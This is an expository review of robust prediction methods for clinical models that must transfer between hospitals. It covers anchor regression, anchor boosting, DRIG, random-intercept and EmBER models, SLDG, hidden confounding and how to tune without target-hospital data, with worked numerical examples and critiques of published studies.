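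The causal slope has the same error at every average dose, but that error is lower than the error of the γ = 5 slope only when the average dose is more than 1.87 from zero, nearly four times as far as in the training units. A moderate γ is therefore the better choice for a new unit that prescribes somewhat more freely than either training unit.

### The worst-case guarantee

The value 1.12 in the table is √5 × 0.5. With γ = 5, anchor regression finds the slope with the smallest worst-case error over all units whose average dose is up to √5 times as far from zero as in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for any number of predictors and hidden variables:

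W(b) + γ·B(b) = largest value of E[(Y − Xb)²] over all shifts v with vvᵀ ⪯ γ·S

Here v is the vector of shifts that a new hospital adds to the predictors, the outcome and the hidden variables. S is the average of vvᵀ over the training hospitals, and ⪯ means "no larger in any direction". The new hospital may therefore differ in the same directions as the training hospitals, by up to √γ times as much. Fitting the model does not require knowing S or the causal graph.

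The theorem assumes that every variable is a linear function of the others plus noise, with the same coefficients in every hospital, and that hospitals differ only by constant amounts added to the variables. A hospital that gives every patient a higher dose fits this model, but one whose staff react more strongly to severity does not, because a coefficient has changed. The theorem also assumes that no predictor, outcome or hidden variable influences the anchor.

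The original proof assumed that the data were equally noisy in every hospital, which is unrealistic for ICUs. Londschien shows that the theorem holds without this assumption, but it then bounds the error for a hospital with average noise, so the error in a noisier hospital can exceed the bound.

Instrumental-variable regression also requires that the hospital affect the outcome only through the recorded predictors. Anchor regression does not, but when this requirement fails, its large-γ limit is no longer a causal effect. Suppose the unit with higher doses also has better nursing, which lowers creatinine by 0.25, while worse nursing in the other unit raises it by 0.25. The slope then tends to 0.5 as γ grows, although the effect of the dose is still 1. This slope protects against large errors in new units where higher doses come with better nursing, but in a unit with an average dose of 2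 and ordinary nursing, its squared error is 2.75, compared with 1.15 for pooled regression.

The causal effect is not always the best target for prediction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated a shift in the hidden confounder itself, as when a new hospital admits patients who are sicker in ways the records don't capture. Predictions from the true causal coefficient were less accurate than those from both pooled regression and anchor regression at every simulated shift size.

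Anchor regression is also limited by how much a few hospitals can reveal. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) reports a simulated setting, with an environment indicator as the anchor, in which anchor regression did not reach the causal coefficients however large γ became. The two-hospital example from earlier sections has the same problem. Infection load (X1), organ damage (Y) and test ordering (X2) are all higher by 1 on average in hospital B, so any rule whose two weights add up to 1 has the same mean error in both hospitals. The pooled regression, 0.38·X1 + 0.62·X2, already meets this condition, so anchor regression returns it unchanged at every γ, even though the pooled rule's reliance on test ordering is what makes it fail in a new hospital.

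The penalty also averages over hospitals, so a rare but unusual hospital has little effect on it. In an example by Londschien, 90% of the data come from environments with a shift of size 1 in one direction, and 10% from environments with a shift of size 3 in another. Protecting against the rare shift requires γ = 10, which is more than the common direction needs. His variant averages over only the worst 10% of the data and protects against the same shift with γ = 1. He tested it on New York taxi fares but not on clinical data.

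### Anchor boosting

Many clinical models use boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Londschien and colleagues adapted the anchor penalty to them. With the source database as the anchor and a continuous outcome, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start by predicting the average outcome for everyone.
2. For each observation, calculate the current error plus (γ − 1) times the average error in its database.
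3. Fit a small tree to these numbers. This decides how to split the patients into groups, called leaves.
4. Find the best value to add in each leaf.
5. Add a tenth of the tree's values to the predictions and return to step 2.

Step 4 differs from ordinary boosting, which can treat each leaf separately. Under the anchor penalty, changing the prediction in one leaf alters the average error of every database with patients in that leaf, and this changes the best values for the other leaves. The algorithm therefore solves for all the leaf values at once:

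leaf values = −(LᵀHL)⁻¹ Lᵀg

L indicates which leaf each observation falls into, and g and H are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the predictions. For squared error, this gives the exact optimum. An earlier version without second derivatives needed much smaller steps, and it diverged whenever γ was 50 or more, even with a step size of 0.001.

Yes-or-no outcomes require a different loss, which comes from the probit model. The model produces a score f and predicts a risk of Φ(f), the share of a standard normal distribution below f. The outcome y is coded as 1 or −1, and the method replaces the ordinary error with the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to f, y·φ(f)/Φ(y·f), where φ is the normal density. Its magnitude is large when the model gave the observed outcome a very low probability. The more familiar logistic model would make the penalized loss non-convex,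 which could make the second-order updates unstable.

The worst-case guarantee covers only linear models, so it does not apply to boosting. The only support for boosting is a preliminary result for an infinite γ and the expectation that evening out the average errors will help as it does in the linear case. Trees have the practical advantage that their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data, whereas a linear model keeps extrapolating.

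### Nine intensive care databases

Londschien and colleagues tested both versions on about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. The percentages below are shares of the prediction times, not of the patients:

| Database | Country | Patients | Circulatory failure within 8 hours | Kidney injury within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | USA | 188,257 | 17.8% | 10.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | USA | 65,204 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
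| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| MIMIC-III (2001–2008) | USA | 27,337 | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Salzburg | Austria | 21,403 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Netherlands | 19,993 | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Northwestern | USA | 22,969 | 15.1% | 4.3% |
| Zhejiang children's hospital | China | 12,565 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Zigong | China | 2,583 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The first six are the core databases. The researchers classed the last three as very dissimilar before looking at any results. Northwestern, from 12 hospitals around Chicago, has sparser records, the Zhejiang patients are children, and Zigong includes only patients with a suspected infection. To test on a core database, the researchers trained models on the other five, and to test on a dissimilar one, they trained on all six core databases.

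Besides the two yes-or-no outcomes in the table, the models predicted log lactate four hours ahead and log creatinine 24 hours ahead. Each task had 100 to 200 features summarizing about 20 measurements and treatments over the preceding hours.

For creatinine, anchor boosting lowered the squared error by about 1% in eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and Northwestern, and by about 3% in the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression gained 1% to 3% in Salzburg, Zigong and the children's hospital, and less in eICU and MIMIC-III. For kidney injury, anchor boosting improved the AuPRC by about 1% in some databases and about 4% in the children's hospital. Results for lactate and circulatory failure were also mixed, and the databases with gains were often the dissimilar ones.

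These figures describe what a well-chosen γ could achieve. Cross-validation on the training databases usually picked a γ between 1 and 4, which was too small for the dissimilar targets.

The researchers converted the 1% gain into an equivalent number of patients. They drew 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target database, repeated each draw 20 times, and trained models on those patients alone. They then found how many local patients the median local model needed to match the model trained elsewhere. With a good γ, this number roughly doubled for boosting in MIMIC-III and for linear anchor regression in eICU, Salzburg and Zigong. Once a model has a few thousand patients, its error falls so slowly that matching even a small improvement takes many more patients.

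The 3% gain at the children's hospital was the largest in percentage terms, but it was equivalent to relatively few extra local patients. Fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the external models there, with or without the penalty, so almost any local data would have helped more. The method therefore helped most where hospitals differ most when the gain is measured in squared error, but not when it is measured in equivalent patients.

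### Which variable to use as the anchor

All the results so far used the database as the anchor. For the lactate task, Londschien and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

- the database combined with the type of admission, insurance, ward and year, where recorded
- the diagnosis codes
- the patient's identity, so that each patient is a group of their own

Linear anchor regression improved predictions for Salzburg, Northwestern and the children's hospital with each of these anchors. Boosting showed a similar but noisier pattern.

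The gains with diagnosis codes are surprising, because the outcome can influence the codes. In the diuretic example, suppose the patients all come from a single unit and the anchor is whether their creatinine rose more than average. As γ grows, the slope then moves from the ordinary 1.5 up to 2, further from the true effect of 1. The ICU codes evidently did not track lactate as closely as this anchor tracks creatinine. They also describe chronic illness and the reason for admission, which precede the outcome.

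Patient identity is also a strange anchor because the number of observations per patient limits the strength of the penalty. With one observation per patient, the anchor explains the whole error, so the penalty multiplies the entire loss by γ and does not change the fitted model. Londschien shows that for groups of equal size with independent errors, the effective γ cannot exceed the group size, because the average error of a small group is mostly noise. In the lactate task, eICU has about 2.7 prediction times per patient and Salzburg about 23, so the penalty can only be mild in eICU. The penalty targets errors that persist through a patient's stay.

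The researchers conclude that anchor regression is useful more widely than its theory implies, which is encouraging for developers who lack an ideal anchor. But if four such different groupings all help the same three databases, the benefit may have little to do with identifying the true source of the shift. The penalty may work partly as ordinary regularization, which shrinks coefficients to prevent overfitting. In the linear models, the best γ fell about tenfold whenever the conventional penalty on the coefficients rose tenfold, which supports this explanation.

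### DRIG: using differences in variance

Anchor regression learns only from differences in averages. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, introduced a method that also learns from differences in spread. They call it DRIG, for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It starts from a reference environment, the one with the smallest error R₀, and minimizes

R₀ + γ · Σ ωₑ · (Rₑ − R₀)

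Rₑ is the average squared error in environment e, and the weights ωₑ sum to 1. Setting γ = 1 gives pooled regression. If environments differ only in their averages, DRIG is the same as anchor regression.

The two-hospital example shows the difference. Test ordering is unstable there because its noise variance, s², is 0.25 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B, and anchor regression has no way of using that. With A as the reference and equal weights, DRIG gives test ordering a weight of 1/(1.25 + 0.375γ) and infection load the rest:

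| Mean squared error | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital (s² = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or anchor regression, any γ | 0.24 | 0.53 | 3.56 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 (0.68·X1 + 0.32·X2) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| DRIG, γ = 23 (0.90·X1 + 0.10·X2) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DRIG's guarantee has the same form as anchor regression's but also covers changes in variance. It still requires a linear model, and it adds the assumption that the reference environment varies no more than any other environment in any direction. Hospital A meets this condition, but real hospitals often will not, because the one with the most uniform patients may not also have the most consistent staff.

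DRIG also loses its advantage when the outcome is noisier in some hospitals. If the noise in organ damage had variance 4 in hospital B instead of 1, DRIG would give test ordering a weight of 0.8 at every γ, the same as pooled regression. The extra noise makes infection load look as unreliable as test ordering.

Shen and colleagues tried DRIG on one clinical task, predicting a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after ICU admission. They trained it on 784 patients from eICU, with the four US regions as environments, and tested it on 67 patients from MIMIC-III. The 31 predictors were 17 measurements and patient characteristics plus 14 indicators of missing values. DRIG had a lower test error than anchor regression and GroupDRO, neither of which improved on pooled regression.

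This is weak evidence for hospital use. With 67 patients, a mean squared error has a standard error of roughly 17% of its value, although comparing two methods on the same patients is somewhat more precise. The training set is less than half a percent of the stays in eICU, and the eICU regions may be too similar to offer much variation to learn from. The improvement may be real, but the researchers note that the assumption about the reference environment did not hold in these data, so the theorem does not explain it.

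### Extensions to nonlinear models and single data sets

*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) presents a two-step method with a worst-case guarantee for shifts of limited size, which neither anchor boosting nor a DRIG-trained neural network has. A neural network first compresses the predictors into a few hidden features and is trained to make their distribution close to normal within each environment. DRIG then fits a linear model to these features.

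The guarantee holds if the network recovers the true underlying features up to a linear transformation and a constant, and if those features and the outcome follow a linear causal model. The noise and the shifts must have elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution, and the average effect of a shift on the outcome must pass through the features. Under these conditions, no other prediction function, linear or not, has a smaller worst-case error. Sola and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on gene activity in human cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. On the cell data, it generally predicted better than IRM and pooled training. They did not test it on patient records, where nobody knows the true features and the conditions would be hard to check.

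*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for developers who have data from only one hospital and no useful anchor. The method creates artificial environments by reweighting the single data set. It assumes that the outcome equals a causal prediction plus noise that is independent of that prediction. The squared error of the causal prediction is then the same on average among patients with low predicted values as among those with high ones. For each possible threshold, the method groups the patients whose predictions fall below it, and it penalizes a model whose error differs between these groups.

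In a simulation with one cause and one consequence of the outcome, pooled training had a squared error of 2.86 on data like the training data and between 8.93 and 13.86 after the consequence changed its behavior. The new method had an error of about 4.0 in every case. The simulation deliberately used noise that was not normal, because with normally distributed data the errors of an ordinary linear regression are independent of its predictions, so the penalty does not distinguish that regression from the causal one. In hospital A, for example, the penalty would not rule out 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2.

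Yang and colleagues also used the gene data, with 50 held-out environments for testing. When the training data included no environments in which a gene had been suppressed, their method had a worst-case error of 0.74, compared with 1.11 for pooled regression. With one such environment, the error was 0.73 for their method, 0.99 for DRIG, and 0.72 for the two combined. With all ten, it was 0.69 for DRIG alone and 0.68 for the combination. They chose each method's settings by its error in the test environments, so these results are best cases.

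They report no test on clinical data, and a yes-or-no outcome such as death would violate their main assumption. Even a perfect model has an average squared error of 0.09 among patients whose true risk is 10% and 0.25 among those whose true risk is 50%. That difference would increase the penalty on the correct model.

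## Modelling the differences between environments instead of removing them

The methods described so far try to keep a model from depending on differences between hospitals. Several recent methods estimate those differences instead. The case for this is clearest when the hospital itself affects the outcome. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give the example of hospitals that use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Two patients with identical lungs can then get different diagnoses, so in general no set of features has the same relation to the outcome in every hospital.

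### One offset per hospital

A random-intercept model gives each hospital its own baseline risk and shares everything else. For a yes-or-no outcome:

log-odds of the outcome = f(x) + u, where u ~ N(0, σ²)

The same function f turns a patient's record x into a score in every hospital. Each hospital has its own offset u, and σ measures how much these offsets vary. Clinical researchers have long used the version in which f is a weighted sum of the predictors. Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction models for clustered data*, compared this version with ordinary logistic regression on data from 1,642 surgical patients. Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2026), in *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They fit the model by finding the f and σ that make the recorded outcomes most probable, averaged over every value each hospital's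 offset could take. For yes-or-no outcomes this average has no exact formula, so they compute it by solving a differential equation numerically.

A new hospital's offset is unknown, so the prediction has to average over the possible offsets too. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* (2015) examines this step. Suppose σ = 1 and a patient's score is −2. The patient's risk is 12% in a hospital with an offset of 0, 27% with an offset of 1 and 5% with an offset of −1. The average over all hospitals is 15.5%, so setting the offset to zero would understate the risk. Slavutsky and Blei point out that averaging never changes which of the two outcomes is more likely. It doesn't change the ranking of patients either, so the AUROC stays the same. But a ward with an alarm threshold of 15% would miss this patient if it used the 12% estimate.

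The averaged risk is still wrong for most individual hospitals. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (2019) warns that models that ignore centers are poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets worse as the centers differ more. A random-intercept model has the same problem when applied to a new hospital.

Estimating σ takes many hospitals. With five, even if their offsets were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for σ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With the 179 eICU hospitals that Singh and colleagues used, the interval would extend only about 10% either side of the estimate. Small hospitals are less of a problem here than for ICP, because each adds only one offset.

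The model also assumes that a hospital's offset is unrelated to its patients' predictors. The diuretic example from the section on anchor regression violates this assumption. With many patients per unit, a random-intercept model estimates the confounded slope of 1.5, not the true effect of 1, with offsets of −0.25 for the unit with higher doses and 0.25 for the other. In a new unit with an average dose of 2, its squared error is 1.75, compared with 1.40 for pooled regression and 1.02 for anchor regression with γ = 5. Anchor regression does better because it uses the unconfounded differences between units, which the offsets absorb in the random-intercept model.

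If severity differed between units but not among the patients within each unit, the slope within units would be the true effect, and the random-intercept model would recover it. *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster* (2021) addresses this kind of link between hospitals' offsets and their patients' predictors.

Slavutsky and Blei ran one medical test, using the Camelyon17 dataset to detect tumor in tissue images from several hospitals. On hospitals left out of training, their model had higher accuracy and lower log loss than pooled training, IRM, V-REx and a method that penalizes poor calibration in each environment. An important difference from patient records is that whether a piece of tissue contains tumor does not depend on the hospital, even though staining and scanners vary between hospitals.

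### Hidden patient states

*Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EmBER, a method for hospitals that differ in their mix of patients, a difference that a single offset cannot describe. EmBER assumes that each patient is in some unrecorded state, z. How common each state is, p(z | e), varies between environments, but patients in the same state have the same distribution of measurements, p(x | z), and the same risk, p(y | z), everywhere.

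For a new patient, EmBER makes a prediction in four steps:

1. One network estimates the probability that the patient came from each training environment, judging only by the record.
2. For each environment, other networks estimate which states are likely for a patient with this record there. The outcome is still unknown, so this estimate averages over both possibilities.
3. A shared network converts the states into a risk, giving one prediction per environment.
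4. The final prediction is the average of these risks, weighted by the probabilities from step 1.

Suppose 10% of patients in hospital A and 50% in hospital B have an unrecorded infection. A blood marker is high in 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others. Sepsis follows in 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others. If the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients, the predictions are:

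| Marker | Weights on A and B | Risk in A and B | Weighted average | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.34 and 0.66 | 35% and 74% | 61% | 54% |
| Low | 0.60 and 0.40 | 12% and 26% | 18% | 19% |

A high marker value makes hospital B the more likely source, so B's prediction gets more weight. Slavutsky and colleagues prove in a similar example that equal weights give a biased answer no matter how many hospitals contribute data.

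The 61% is also the share of patients with a high marker who develop sepsis when the two hospitals' data are pooled. EmBER and pooled training therefore estimate the same number, and EmBER can only do better by estimating it more accurately from limited data. The simulation results are consistent with this. With six training environments, EmBER was 93% accurate in new environments and pooled training was 58% accurate. With 36, pooled training and the other methods improved substantially, and the gap became much smaller.

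Slavutsky and Blei had already objected that an average over the training environments describes those environments and not the wider population of hospitals. EmBER's final step is such an average. In the example with the proof, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of environments, so halving it takes about four times as many hospitals.

### EmBER's sepsis study

Slavutsky and colleagues used data from the PhysioNet 2019 Challenge, a public competition on early sepsis prediction. They took up to 15,000 patients from each of the challenge's two sources, A and B, and divided each source by the recorded ICU unit (unit 1, unit 2 or unknown), which gave six environments. They trained on five and tested on the sixth, the patients from source A with an unknown unit.

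The task was to use data from the first 24 hours of a patient's stay to predict whether they would develop sepsis later in the stay, so the study excluded anyone who already had it by the end of those 24 hours. The predictors were demographic details and, for each vital sign or laboratory test, the last value, mean, minimum, maximum and share of missing values. The researchers dropped any predictor that was missing for more than 5% of the training data. The share of missing values can always be calculated, so it would have passed this filter even for rarely ordered tests. All the models could therefore learn from staff's ordering habits.

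The comparison included pooled training, IRM, V-REx and Fishr, which penalises differences in gradient variance between environments. All methods used the same small network. The table gives means and what appear to be standard deviations over repeated runs. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

| Method | AUROC | AuPRC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmBER | 0.740 ± 0.008 | 0.179 ± 0.008 | 0.028 ± 0.009 |
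| IRM | 0.724 ± 0.012 | 0.169 ± 0.012 | 0.023 ± 0.004 |
| V-REx | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.154 ± 0.011 | 0.029 ± 0.007 |
| Fishr | 0.697 ± 0.014 | 0.156 ± 0.008 | 0.039 ± 0.005 |
| Pooled training | 0.692 ± 0.017 | 0.153 ± 0.013 | 0.039 ± 0.004 |

EmBER improved AUROC by 0.048 over pooled training (p = 0.003), a large gain for this field. Its lead over IRM could be due to chance (p = 0.112), and IRM was slightly better calibrated.

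However, the test was mild. Source A also supplied two of the five training environments, so the model did not have to move to an unfamiliar hospital system. "Unknown" means that the type of ward was not recorded. If those patients were a mixture from A's two units, the test favored a method that treats new patients as a mixture of the training environments. There was only one test environment, so the spread in the table does not measure how results would vary between hospitals.

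The same researchers also predicted colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, training on three patient cohorts and testing on a fourth. EmBER had a log loss of 0.850, compared with 1.685 for pooled training. Predicting a 50% risk for every patient would have given a lower loss, 0.693, so neither model's probabilities were usable in that cohort.

### A classifier for each kind of patient

Hospital labels may be too crude to capture the differences that matter. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, give the example of fever, which is a normal response to a viral infection but a bad sign in a patient with heart failure. Their method, SLDG, groups patients without using hospital labels and trains a classifier for each group.

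A network first summarizes each type of information in a patient's record separately, such as diagnoses, treatments and medications. SLDG then clusters patients separately for each type, because clustering on all combinations would produce far too many groups. Each cluster has a classifier that compares a patient with two reference points. One starts as the average of the cluster's patients with the outcome, and the other as the average of those without it. The prediction for a new patient is a weighted average of the classifiers' predictions, with more weight on the clusters closest to the patient. SLDG repeats the clustering as the network improves.

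Wu and colleagues tested SLDG on readmission within 15 days and on death. In eICU they trained on three US regions and tested on the Midwest, which they chose because a pilot study had shown the largest loss there. In MIMIC-IV they trained on patients from before 2014 and tested on later ones. The oracle model trained on the test region or period itself. Each cell gives AuPRC, then AUROC:

| Task | Pooled training | Best other method | SLDG | Oracle |
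|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, readmission | 0.104, 0.510 | 0.167, 0.578 | 0.186, 0.623 | 0.219, 0.677 |
| eICU, death | 0.230, 0.803 | 0.259, 0.818 | 0.268, 0.824 | 0.271, 0.839 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 0.237, 0.665 | 0.250, 0.679 | 0.274, 0.690 | 0.282, 0.693 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 0.374, 0.861 | 0.393, 0.887 | 0.416, 0.899 | 0.428, 0.898 |

SLDG had the best scores of any method that did not use data from the test region or period. For readmission in eICU, pooled training performed close to random guessing, and SLDG closed about two thirds of the AUROC gap between pooled training and the oracle. The readmission rate was 29% in the West and 10% in the Midwest, so the regions may have recorded readmissions differently.

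Wu and colleagues report that all these gains over the best other method are statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The scores come from 1,000 random redraws of the data and have a standard deviation of about 0.01, while SLDG's lead in AuPRC for predicting death in eICU is 0.009. If they counted each redraw as an independent observation in their t-tests, almost any difference would have been significant.

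The results also depend heavily on the clustering. Replacing the study's procedure with ordinary k-means, with the same number of clusters, lowered the AUROC for readmission in eICU from 0.623 to 0.553, below the best other method. The study is also a poor test of IRM, because it lists IRM among the methods that need no environment labels, although IRM's penalty compares environments.

### When hidden confounders shift

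Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, make a more general case against invariance. If the distribution of a hidden confounder, such as severity, differs between hospitals, the predictors, the outcome rate and the relation between them can all change at once. The relation stays the same only among patients with the same value of the confounder, which nobody has recorded.

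In the simulation, the outcome rose with a predictor within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data sloped downward because the hidden confounder had a different average in each environment. IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO also got the direction wrong. Adding summaries of each environment, such as the predictor's mean and spread, restored the correct direction. To do the same for a new hospital, a developer would need records from a batch of its patients, but not their outcomes.

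Their theoretical argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. For features φ, prediction Ŷ and environment E, they derive

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

when a hidden confounder affects both sides and the predictors are either all causes or all consequences of the outcome. The first term on the right is what the features reveal about the outcome within environments. The second is what the final prediction leaves unused. Nothing in the formula rewards sameness across environments, so Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each one.

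The formula does not hold in general. Suppose hospital A admits severe cases and gives 90% of them a drug, and 50% of its patients die. Hospital B admits mild cases and gives 10% of them the drug, and 10% of its patients die. The drug has almost no effect on death. Within either hospital, knowing who received it barely helps predict death, so the first term is close to zero. But if we pool equal numbers of patients from each hospital, 46% of treated patients and 14% of untreated patients die, so the drug does predict death. That information comes entirely from the difference between the hospitals, and using it could produce wrong predictions in a third hospital that gives the drug to mild cases.

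Reddy and colleagues also measured shifts in eight public data sets, including the diabetes readmission data, and took the results as a sign of hidden confounding. For readmission, they estimated the shift in the relation between predictors and outcome at 2.03. This can't be right, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information. Every kind of shift can also occur without a hidden confounder, as in the two-hospital example with infection load and test ordering.

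Their comparison of predictor sets is better evidence. Across several data sets, most of them not medical, boosted trees averaged 69.9% accuracy in new environments when they used only clear causes of the outcome and 77.0% when they used all available predictors. The extra predictors may act as proxies for hidden confounders, or the list of clear causes may have been drawn up so cautiously that it left out stable predictors.

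A proxy is useful in a new hospital only if it relates to severity there much as it did in training. This is more likely for a lactate value than for the decision to order the test. Reddy and colleagues simulated only the favorable case, in which the proxy responds to the confounder identically in every environment.

### The average hospital or the worst one

Random-intercept models and EmBER are designed to predict well on average across new hospitals, provided those hospitals come from the same population as the training hospitals. GroupDRO and anchor regression instead limit the error in the worst case they cover. In the two-hospital example, the stable rule has a squared error of 1 everywhere, while the pooled rule averages about 0.39 in hospitals like A and B and 3.56 where test ordering is very noisy. If one in ten new hospitals has such noisy ordering, the pooled rule's average error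 is 0.70. Its average error stays below the stable rule's until about one in five new hospitals is noisy, but its worst error is more than three times as high.

Slavutsky and Blei show that if the hospital has no direct effect on the outcome and the record captures the stable causes completely, the simplest features that predict best on average are also invariant. If the record captures the causes only partly, features that vary between hospitals can still contain information about those causes, and removing those features raises the average error.

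A company that supplies hundreds of hospitals might reasonably accept the pooled rule's lower average. A single hospital should care more about whether it orders tests the way the training hospitals did, which it can partly check from its records before any outcomes are known.

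## Tuning and testing without data from the target hospital

Most of these methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy in the training hospitals the model gives up for stability, such as λ in IRM or γ in anchor regression. The best value depends on how far the target hospital differs from the training hospitals, and the developer has no data from it. The usual solution is to treat some of the available hospitals as if they were new:

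1. Split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's records are in the same part.
2. Set aside whole environments for the final test.
3. Choose the settings by holding out other environments in turn.
4. Tune pooled training just as carefully and compare the two on the test environments.
5. Repeat everything with new random seeds and with different test environments.

### Splitting by patient and by hospital

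Londschien and colleagues split every database by patient, with 85% for training and 15% for testing. Their data contain about 25 observations per patient, and if some of a patient's observations were in the training data and others in the test data, a model could score well by recognizing the patient.

The same patients can also appear in two databases. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital and cover some of the same years, so Londschien and colleagues kept only the MIMIC-III records from the hospital's older information system. When they tested on MIMIC-III, the training data still included MIMIC-IV, so that test measured transfer to an earlier period rather than to a new hospital.

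Splitting by patient is not enough to estimate accuracy in a new hospital. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used 103,438 heart tracings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained four kinds of model on four sources, tested them on the fifth, and compared the results with the estimates from two forms of cross-validation on the training data. Random splits overestimated the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average. Leaving out one source at a time gave average errors between −0.03 and 0.004, but individual estimates were still off by about 0.03 to 0.14, depending on the model. Most of the sources had no patient identifiers, so some of the overestimate from random splits may come from patients with tracings on both sides of a split.

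The developer should calculate the AUROC within each held-out hospital and average the results, rather than rank all the held-out patients together. Suppose four hospitals of equal size have mortality rates of 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and a useless model gives every patient the average mortality of its training hospitals. It predicts 6% for the hospital with the highest mortality and 8% for the one with the lowest. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each hospital but 0.40 over all patients together. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes this effect and how it can bias tuning against stronger regularization, which keeps predictions closer to the training average.

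### Which patients to tune on

The simplest way to tune a model is to hold out some patients from the training hospitals and pick the setting with the lowest error. For a stability penalty, this tends to favor no penalty at all. In the two-hospital example, infection load causes organ damage, staff order tests in response, and s² measures how inconsistently they do so. These are the squared errors of DRIG, trained on hospitals A and B:

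| γ | New patients from A and B | Validation hospital, s² = 1 | Validation hospital, s² = 4 | Target hospital, s² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled regression) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.66 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Tuning on new patients from A and B selects γ = 1, the worst choice for the target hospital. Tuning on a separate validation hospital leads to a better choice, but how much better depends on the hospital. Using one that resembles B selects γ = 2, and using one with much less consistent staff selects γ = 10.

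A method that compares environments needs at least two of them in every fit. A developer who leaves one hospital out for tuning therefore needs at least three training hospitals, plus another for the final test.

Experiments have not shown that this kind of tuning reliably finds better settings. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried 64 settings for each of 14 test environments in two image collections. His rule kept the 16 settings that did best on held-out images from the training environments. From those, it chose the setting with the highest accuracy on whole environments left out of training, minus a penalty for variation between environments. Compared with taking the best setting on held-out images, the rule changed accuracy by 0.097 percentage points (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960). It did better in five environments and worse in nine, although all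 14 of its choices had looked more robust during tuning.

Zaveri tuned learning rates, dropout and similar settings for ordinary training, not the strength of a stability penalty. Results on familiar patients may be good enough for choosing ordinary settings. In five of six searches in *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the setting that did best on familiar data was not the best on at least one outside data set, but the differences were small. To tune a penalty designed to give up accuracy on familiar patients, a developer has little choice but to hold out hospitals or rely on outside knowledge.

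### How tuning on the test environment inflates results

In the table above, a researcher who tuned on the target hospital's outcomes would pick γ = 23 and report an error of 0.90. A real developer would not have those outcomes, and the same method might then have an error of 1.00, 2.50 or 3.56. With small test sets, the lowest error among many settings is also partly due to chance.

This practice was common in early research on domain generalization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test collection called DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven sets of images under identical conditions. On the colored digits, the accuracy of IRM and pooled training depended heavily on the data used for tuning:

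| Data used for tuning | Pooled training, colored digits | IRM, colored digits | Pooled training, all seven sets | IRM, all seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Training environments left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM was well ahead on the colored digits only when the researchers tuned on the test environment. With either of the other two tuning procedures, it averaged about one point below pooled training across all seven datasets. No method beat pooled training by more than about one point on average under any of the three procedures.

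Tuning by leaving out whole environments did worse than tuning on held-out images. For pooled training, the loss was 3.2 points, and about four fifths of it came from the colored digits. That dataset had only two training environments, so each model fitted during tuning was trained on just one. The differences were much smaller on the other image sets.

### Choosing γ in the nine-database study

Londschien and colleagues chose γ, usually between 1 and 4, by leaving out one training database at a time and averaging the error over the databases left out. In the linear theory, γ = 4 covers shifts up to twice as large as those in the training data, which is reasonable for another general adult ICU but too little for a children's hospital. Tuning used only the six core databases, so it could not account for the larger γ that children's data would need.

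γ and λ, here the strength of the ordinary penalty on the coefficients, need tuning together, because in the linear models the best γ fell about tenfold whenever λ rose tenfold. Prior knowledge of how large the shifts will be, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggested using to set γ, is therefore not enough by itself.

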